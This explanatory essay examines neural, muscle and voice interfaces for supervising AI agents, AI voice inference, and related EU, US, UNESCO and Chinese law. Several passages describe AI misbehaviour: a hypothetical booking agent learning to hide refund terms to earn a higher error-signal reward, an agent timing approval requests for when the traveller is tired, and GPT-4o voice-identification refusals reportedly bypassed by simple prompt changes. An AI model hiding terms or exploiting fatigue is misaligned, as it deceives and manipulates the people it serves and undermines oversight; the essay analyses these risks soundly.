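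When the robot acted on a misreading of someone, the person's brain produced a second response, about twice as strong as the first. A classifier could detect this response with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance, in the most common case, where the robot had chosen correctly and then wrongly switched. The researchers did this only on recorded data. A robot arm can change direction twice without doing harm, but a booking agent could use the second response only if it announced each correction before acting on it.

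### Adding a muscle signal

The same group then combined brain signals with gestures. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had seven untrained people supervise a robot that moved a drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. If the EEG suggested a mistake, the robot stopped, and the person chose a target by bending a wrist left or right, which muscle sensors on the forearm detected. People could also interrupt with a gesture at any time. The robot's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and its final choice in 97.3%.

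The good results probably came mostly from the muscle signals. Given one recording with a mistake and one without, the EEG networks would pick out the one with the mistake only about 70% of the time. The muscle classifier missed about a third of left gestures and 15% of right ones, but people could repeat a missed gesture. In five hours, it registered only 17 gestures that nobody had made.

The experiment had no condition with muscle signals alone, so it can't show how much the brain signals added. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed ones when the EEG stopped the robot and the person then gestured, and 5.6 seconds longer when the EEG detected nothing and the person interrupted by gesture. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, but these delays give no sign that the brain signal saved time.

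### Why most alarms would be false

These robots made mistakes in about 30% of trials by design. An agent that bad would be useless for booking travel, and a detector works much less well with a better agent. If *p* is the share of actions that are mistakes, *s* the share of mistakes the detector flags (its sensitivity) and *c* the share of correct actions it leaves alone (its specificity), then

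share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The table assumes that *s* and *c* are both 80%, which is better than the MIT detectors managed on single recordings.

| In 1,000 actions | Agent wrong 30% of the time | Agent wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 300 | 20 |
| Mistakes flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Correct actions flagged | 140 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 63% | 7.5% |

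With the better agent, more than nine in ten alarms are false. Half would be real only if the detector raised no alarm for about 98.4% of correct actions.

A detector this poor could still be useful if an alarm only made the agent pause. Suppose each pause takes five seconds. The 212 pauses would take about 18 minutes and catch 16 mistakes, or just over a minute per mistake, which is worthwhile if a mistake costs 400 euros. The detector would be far too inaccurate if each alarm cancelled a booking. For the pauses to help, the traveller would have to keep taking them seriously after dozens of false alarms, which people are bad at.

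A more basic problem is that the supervisor has already noticed the mistakes the detector is supposed to catch, so she could usually just say "stop". The brain signal is most useful when half a second matters, as with a robot arm moving towards someone's hand, or when she can't easily speak or move.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Brain signals help least with the most dangerous errors, which are the ones the supervisor misses. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG of 27 people as they checked AI-written sentences about pictures. Half the sentences contained a false detail. Participants saw each picture for six seconds, then read the sentence one word at a time. They judged 84% of the sentences correctly.

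People's brains responded more strongly to false words than to true ones within the first 300 milliseconds, but only when they caught the false word. A classifier could use the EEG to predict whether a sentence contained false information, but it worked less well when the person had been fooled. Error-related potentials after a robot's movement are a different response, but a detector that relies on them would probably also work less well when the person misses the error.

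If the traveller notices only half of the better agent's 20 mistakes, the detector flags eight of those ten and about two of the others by chance. Only ten of the 206 alarms are then real, just under 5%. If she has only earbuds and the agent never mentions the refund terms, her brain can't react to a mistake about them.

Monitoring whether the traveller is paying attention may be more useful than monitoring whether she has spotted an error. In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA tested a system that estimated a person's engagement from EEG and could hand an automated task back to the person when engagement fell. A booking agent could similarly hold a payment if the traveller didn't seem to have taken in the amount. The results from Zhu and colleagues give this some support, since the early responses that were missing are ones researchers associate with attention. But those results are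 averages over many words, and the researchers knew which words were false. An agent would have to rely on a single reading, with no information about where its own mistake was. A camera that checks whether her eyes reached the fare conditions would be simpler and probably more reliable, although she could look at them without understanding them.

### Training an agent on people's reactions

Some researchers want to use brain signals to train agents rather than to stop them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical score called a reward. Engineers usually have to write rules that calculate the reward, or ask people to judge the system's behaviour. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), error-related potentials are attractive because people produce them involuntarily and so can give feedback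 without interrupting the task.

Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this method to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability that an EEG recording contained an error-related potential, and the arm's reward included one minus that probability. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% for an arm with a carefully engineered reward and 0% for one that was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions. On these figures, the brain-trained arm fell well short of the arm with the engineered reward, though Kim calls their performance comparable and results varied a lot between runs.

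The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, so none of them had seen this arm. The thesis therefore shows that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that the signal conveys how people would like the arm to move. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), which used an arm with seven joints, also found that decoded error signals sped up learning.

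Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot. The recordings tracked blood oxygen with near-infrared light, which gives a slower signal than EEG. The brain data helped a robot learn faster, and the benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so it probably came from the signal. But the data helped only early in training and made no difference once the robot succeeded more than about 20% of the time, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise capable agents this way.

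The decoder also learned from labels showing how close each action was to the best one, as computed by a near-optimal robot controller. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. Engineers have little need for a person's brain signals if they already have a controller that can identify the right action. Without such a controller, they need another way to find out what the person thinks.

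*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG to estimate how satisfied someone is with an image and adjusts the image generator accordingly. Its main purpose is to help people who can't easily type or speak.

Another weakness of a reward based on error signals is that a mistake nobody notices earns as much as a correct action. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable fare. If it shows the traveller the terms, the decoder might estimate an 80% probability of an error response, giving the agent a reward of 0.2. If it leaves the terms out, the probability might be 20%, and the reward 0.8. Over thousands of bookings, the agent could learn to hide the terms. Stephen Casper and colleagues described a similar problem in 2023 with ordinary human feedback, which can reward systems for misleading the people who rate them. But a suspicious person can at least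 choose to give a low rating, whereas she can't produce an error-related potential at will.

### The argument for merging with AI

Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, and he has always presented it as partly a response to AI. At the company's launch event in 2019, he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that a high-bandwidth brain interface would let them "go along for the ride". In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a person talking to a much faster AI system would be like a tree talking to a person. He suggested that if people could communicate much faster, AI might be better aligned with what humanity collectively wants.

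Altman made a different argument in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so he called a merger between humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario". His idea of merging ranged from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that launched in January 2026. OpenAI invested in its first funding round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the round at $252 million. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, called the investment another layer in an "increasingly circular web of deals" around OpenAI.

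OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent. It describes Merge's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience". It does not claim that brain interfaces would help people oversee AI or make AI safer. That claim comes mostly from Musk and depends on three premises: that slow communication is what limits people's control, that a faster link would give them understanding, and that people would influence the machine through the link more than it would influence them.

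### Is slow communication the problem?

The traveller spends most of her time reading the agent's log and thinking about it, so a faster way to send commands would save her very little time, even though people communicate slowly.

Musk's tree comparison is also a little misleading, because software can wait for an answer without getting bored. But the people who run it may not want to wait, since a company that stops for human approval could lose business to a rival that lets its agents work unsupervised. This is the strongest reason to worry about human speed, but a faster link would only delay the problem. If it made a supervisor *k* times as fast, and the work to supervise doubled every *T* years, she would fall behind again after *T* log₂ *k* years, or about 3.3 years if *k* is 10 and *T* is one year. That assumes she could also judge the work ten times as fast, since sending her verdicts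 faster would not be enough.

OpenAI expects brain interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". That is realistic, but it means some of the extra speed would come from the AI system's guesses, as it does with a copilot for a robotic arm.

### Would a faster link carry understanding?

Nick Bostrom raised this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that human thought is limited less by how fast data can enter the brain than by how fast the brain can make sense of it. The eyes already take in far more than anyone can use. He also pointed out that brains don't store ideas in a standard format. To put "this fare is non-refundable" directly into the traveller's mind, a device would have to use the way her particular brain represents fares and refunds. Even then, she would have to think about whether she might need to cancel.

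Cochlear implants show what a link into the nervous system can do now. They bypass damaged parts of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve. About a million people have received one, and many of them can follow speech again, often after months of practice. But the implant delivers only sound, so the listener still has to understand the words at the speed of speech.

The best reply is that the brain already contains a link of the kind Musk wants. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves, which work together without translating their activity into words. If a brain could learn to use an artificial connection in the same way, perhaps over years, a person might understand an agent's work as directly as she recognises a face. Nothing rules this out, but the two halves of the brain develop together and have similar structures, whereas an AI system represents information differently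 and its developer may replace it within months.

### Who would influence whom?

Musk uses an analogy with the brain to answer the worry that a much smarter AI system would ignore its human partner. In his view, the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, is much cleverer than the limbic system, which produces basic drives, yet it spends most of its time trying to satisfy those drives. He suggests that AI could be a third layer that serves the other two, with people as its source of will. But evolution shaped the cortex and the limbic system together, in bodies where both survive or neither does. A fast connection didn't make the cortex serve those drives, and it wouldn't by itself make an AI system serve a person.

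Altman's essay also contains some evidence against the premise. To show that the merger had already begun, he wrote that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when". If merging looks like that, influence runs from the machine to the person.

In a study published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their writing moved towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. These people could see every suggestion as text and reject it. If a link could also send signals into the brain, a user might find it harder to tell a suggestion from their own thoughts.

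Some separation helps a supervisor for the same reason it helps an auditor. If the traveller suspects that the agent is misleading her, she can close the laptop and call the airline. She would be much worse off if the agent were also helping her think about whether to trust it.

### What brain research could offer instead

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about how useful brain interfaces could be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build machines that defer to people and stay uncertain about what people want.

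The philosopher Robert Long offered a more modest defence in 2021. He suggested that brain recordings might give researchers better data for alignment than people's words and choices alone. Volunteers could provide the data in a laboratory, so no one would have to merge with AI and supervisors wouldn't need implants.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, takes a similar approach on a larger scale. It evaluates several ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including training models partly on brain data, copying features of the brain's architecture, and using neuroscientists' methods to work out what happens inside an artificial network. The last could help supervision most directly, because it would let people inspect the AI system instead of having the system read their brain activity. The roadmap makes a much stronger case for studying brains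 than for connecting them to AI systems, though its proposals are also far from proven.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has argued that people should halt the development of superhuman AI and use the time to make humans more intelligent. Brain interfaces might eventually help with that. But his plan depends on stopping AI progress first, whereas Musk wants them so that people can keep up with AI as it advances.

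### Implant trials and AI progress

To keep up with AI, brain interfaces would have to improve about as fast, and so far they have improved much more slowly. Neuralink's first participant got an implant in January 2024, more than seven years after the company was founded, and its speech trial won't finish until late 2028. In July 2023, surgeons implanted the device that Casey Harrell uses to speak. Over the next three years, OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's voice system twice, and the best voice agents' scores on customer-service tasks roughly doubled within months, though some of that gain may come from changes to the test.

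The number of people with implants would also have to be much larger. If today's total, in the low hundreds, rose tenfold every two years, it would take about 12 years to reach the low hundreds of millions. That would be very fast growth for a device that requires brain surgery. Patients accept the surgery because it can restore their speech or movement, but a healthy person who wants to supervise an agent can read a screen instead. Merge Labs hopes to find safer methods, and wide use would be more plausible if it succeeds.

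AI might also speed up the work. OpenAI expects it to accelerate neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, and better decoders have already made existing implants much more useful. But some problems take years to appear. The Utrecht participant's implant became unreliable only after years of use at home, and AI research could not have shortened the time her doctors needed to observe this.

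## What do these interfaces reveal about the user, and what does the law require?

When the traveller says "book it", the sound of her voice may also show who she is, roughly how old she is and whether she is upset. Muscle and brain signals also contain information beyond the command. The company behind the agent may therefore learn a good deal about her, even if she knows little about the agent's work.

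### What can software infer from a voice?

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, AIES 2025) tested whether three models that take in audio directly could name 12 public figures from their voices. The clips came from videos released after GPT-4o's training data ended, and the researchers discarded any clip whose speaker a model could identify from the transcript alone. When OpenAI's GPT-4o answered, it was right 100% of the time for Donald Trump and 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong, with a median of about 46% across the 12 people. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right between 4% and 54% of the time, depending on the person. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, but simple changes to the prompt usually got round the refusals.

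These models are now old and probably recognised voices that appeared often in their training data, so the result doesn't mean they could name the traveller. But a company that already has a recording of her can compare it with a new one. In 2020, Brecht Desplanques and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard test of speaker verification, meaning the software wrongly matched 0.87% of pairs of different speakers and missed the same share of true matches.

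Other traits are harder to infer. In 2016, Seyed Omid Sadjadi and colleagues estimated speakers' ages from phone calls with an average error of about five years. In 2025, Alexa Mazur and colleagues reported on a commercial tool that screens for depression using about 25 seconds of speech. It flagged 71% of people whose questionnaire answers suggested moderate or severe depression, but also about 26% of everyone else. If one user in ten were depressed, fewer than a quarter of the people it flagged would be depressed. Tiredness is harder still to infer; in a 2019 competition to estimate sleepiness from speech, the best entry's estimates had a correlation of just under 0.4 with the speakers' rated sleepiness.

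To test for mood, He et al. used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. They told the models that the speakers were at work in a legal setting, where the models' instructions prohibited detecting emotion. GPT-4o refused to answer for 75 clips, labelled 62 correctly and labelled 37 incorrectly. Given only the transcript, it refused every time, so hearing the voice seems to have made it less likely to follow the instruction. Gemini also refused every time with the transcript, but never with the audio.

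The paper also tested whether a voice can affect a decision that should depend only on the words. Given 43 synthetic voices saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the other two models did not consistently favour men. This is weak evidence of bias by itself, though it fits the stereotyped judgements about speakers in VoxSafeBench.

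He and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each part of a system only the information it needs. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound of someone's speech, but they argue that a cascaded system may be enough for an assistant that only carries out commands. The traveller's voice would then reach only the speech recogniser, and the agent would miss any doubt in how she said "book it". A separate program could detect hesitation and pass only that to the agent, without her age, accent or identity.

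### What do muscle and brain signals add?

There is less evidence on muscle signals. Wrist signals differ between people, which makes it hard to build a shared decoder but could also help to identify a wearer. Laboratory studies have identified people in small groups from their muscle signals, but accuracy tends to fall when the recordings come from different days.

A wristband can also reveal what someone types. In 2024, Viswanath Sivakumar and colleagues at Meta published recordings of 108 people who typed on a keyboard with a muscle-sensing band on each wrist. A general decoder got more than half the characters wrong for new typists. After the researchers adapted it to each person's signals and added a language model, it got fewer than one in ten wrong. A band that the traveller wears to approve payments might therefore pick up parts of her messages too. It would do less well on a random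 password, because a language model can't predict the next character. Muscle signals also change as a muscle tires, but fatigue in the wrist doesn't show that a supervisor is tired in general.

EEG can reveal facts that a person hasn't chosen to share. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people wearing a consumer headset a series of images, such as digits and bank logos, and looked for the stronger brain response that tends to follow a meaningful image. This reduced uncertainty about private facts by roughly 15% to 40% compared with guessing. For the first digit of a PIN, a 40% reduction would be like narrowing ten equally likely digits to four. To use this method, an attacker must control what the person sees, which a malicious app would allow.

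Claims that these interfaces reveal moods or private thoughts need more caution. Consumer EEG headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, and muscle movements and outside noise easily disrupt them (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). Models trained on large collections of brain recordings can't read arbitrary thoughts, and decoding continuous language from brain scans takes hours of recordings from a cooperative person. Researchers have decoded fragments of unprompted inner speech, but only with electrodes inside the brain. A headset that lets an AI agent detect its supervisor's unspoken opinion of a booking remains speculative.

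### Could an agent choose its moment?

Suppose the agent's developer earns a commission on each booking. The agent could ask the traveller for approval when she sounds tired, or tell her that a fare is about to disappear when she sounds anxious. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a system with access to neural signals could steer people's choices before they notice, but they did not test this in an experiment. Experiments by He and colleagues tested whether models detect emotion, not whether they use it to win approval. These papers therefore support only the first step, that a system can roughly detect someone's mood.

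It is also unclear whether tired people say yes more often. In 2014, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a clinic session wore on, including when the drugs wouldn't help. But a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that judges became more likely to refuse as they approached a break, though critics think the order of the cases explains much of this. Perhaps fatigue pushes people towards whichever answer takes less effort, which is usually "yes" when an agent asks for permission to go ahead.

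Even if tired people do approve more, an agent would gain little from a poor tiredness detector. Suppose the traveller approves 20% of bad bookings when she is alert and 40% when she is tired, and she is tired half the time. An agent that asks at random times would get 30% of them approved. A detector whose estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with her true tiredness would be right about 63% of the time when it judged her more tired than usual. Asking only at those times would raise the share approved to about 33%.

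The agent could probably do better by using the time of day. If its training rewarded approvals, it could learn that requests at 11 pm succeed more often than requests at 11 am, without detecting tiredness at all. The developer could also use this pattern to protect her by holding non-urgent payments until morning.

### What does European law forbid?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025 with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

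One ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation and the system learned it in training. The ban might therefore cover the booking agent that learned to ask late at night. But the technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A court might not consider a 400-euro fare significant harm. The Commission says the ban could cover, for example, a game that uses brain-sensing headgear to secretly extract bank details, which is close to what Martinovic and colleagues tried.

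Another ban covers systems that infer emotions at work or in education from biometric data, which includes voice and EEG. If the traveller books trips for her employer, the company can't use an agent that measures her anxiety from her voice. There are narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons, such as detecting stress in someone who works with hazardous chemicals. The ban wouldn't stop the employer's agent from detecting that she is tired, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. It also doesn't cover moods inferred from her written words alone. It doesn't apply if she books her own holiday, and a call centre may track its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

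Read literally, the ban could cover an office worker's brain-controlled keyboard. The Commission interprets "emotions" to include intentions, and a decoder that works out which word someone is trying to say infers an intention from biometric data. The Commission probably didn't intend to ban such keyboards, since it says elsewhere that it does not object to brain interfaces in general. A person who speaks through an approved medical implant would also have a good case for the medical exception.

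### Who has to be told that a machine is speaking?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's guidelines include voice assistants and AI agents among the systems the article covers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

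This rule mainly helps people who haven't chosen to use AI, such as a hotel receptionist who answers a call from the traveller's agent. It doesn't cover systems that work only in the background, so nobody has to tell the traveller that a second model, which she never hears, makes the bookings. The Commission says the notice should help people judge how much to trust the system, but people who learn only that AI is involved still don't know how often it gets dates wrong.

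A business that uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, but doesn't have to say why. A caller might learn that software is analysing her emotions, but not whether the purpose is to comfort her or sell her something. Article 50 separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio and other content. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

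### Does the law give a supervisor a stop button?

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to what a supervisor needs. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar control. A voice system in which "stop" silences the speaker but leaves a payment running would have trouble meeting that last requirement.

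The duty on over-reliance is weaker. Developers must enable overseers "to remain aware" that people tend to rely on AI output automatically, but the article doesn't require overseers to catch a certain share of errors. A developer might argue that a warning and some training are enough, even though general warnings have had weak effects in experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether a system meets these requirements.

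The article isn't yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk deadlines. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Many medical implants would probably be in this group.

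The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes and gives late technical standards as one reason for them. It also softened a duty to train people. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

An agent that books holidays isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14's oversight duties won't apply to it even in 2028. Permission to spend 700 euros of the traveller's money doesn't change that. But emotion recognition is on the list, so the duties would generally apply if the developer added a feature that reads the traveller's mood.

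### Neural data: UNESCO and the American states

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). It warns against monitoring people's brains at work and asks for explicit consent (Smedley, 2025). UNESCO is also concerned with other data that could reveal mental states, which could include voice recordings or wristband signals. UNESCO official Dafna Feinholz said that "humans have to be in the loop" (UN News, 2025), but the Recommendation can't itself give anyone a way to stop a system.

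At least four American states have laws that protect neural data, but they define it differently. The laws Colorado and California passed in 2024 cover measurements of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system, so it leaves out data from a muscle-sensing wristband. Montana's excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as movement, so it probably leaves out the wristband data too. Colorado's law applies only to data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, so it might not cover an agent that used brain signals to estimate stress but never to identify the wearer.

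These laws don't cover voices, but an older Illinois law does. Companies there need written consent to collect a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional one. He and colleagues explain that courts don't treat a plain recording as a voiceprint, but have let some cases proceed because the company could identify people from their voices. It is unclear whether a speech model that can recognise voices stores voiceprints in this sense. In 2024, Illinois limited the damages so they no longer multiply when a company records the same person repeatedly.

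No US federal law deals specifically with neural data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would mainly order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if it isn't law by then.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They are aimed at systems that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users, so they may not cover a simple booking agent. Regulators' December 2025 draft required providers to make clear that the user was talking to AI, show a reminder to anyone who had used a service for two hours without a break, and make the service easy to leave. It also restricted training on users' conversations.

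The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when they found signs of danger, and have a human take over if someone talked about suicide. This is almost the reverse of the European approach, which treats emotion recognition as a risk. A lonely user might be safer under the Chinese approach, but the provider would have to learn more about her. The human who takes over works for the provider, so the rule gives the user no extra control over an agent.

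### What do these rules leave out?

| Rule | Protects privacy? | Discloses that a machine is speaking? | Secures the ability to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Partly, by banning most emotion recognition at work and in education | No | No, though it bans some manipulation |
| EU, Article 50 | Only through notice of emotion recognition | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 14 | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
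| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, but it isn't binding | Not its main aim | Calls for human involvement, but isn't binding |
| State laws on neural data | Yes | No | No |
| MIND Act (bill) | Would order a study | No | No |
| China's rules | Partly | Yes | Only by making it easier to leave the conversation |

None of these rules guarantees that the traveller's "stop" will reach the model that is spending her money. Nor do they require the agent to tell her the refund terms before she agrees, or to keep a record of the decoder's output and what she confirmed. European payment rules do tie her authorisation to a specific amount and payee, and consumer law may get her a refund if the agent misled her. But those laws mostly cover the payment or what happens afterwards, not whether she can follow the work and stop it while it is under way.

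The law also has a gap when an agent times a request for when she is tired. Europe's emotion rules don't cover fatigue, and its ban on manipulation requires significant harm. The state laws on neural data apply only if the agent uses neural data, so they wouldn't cover an agent that learned her habits from the time of day and her past approvals.
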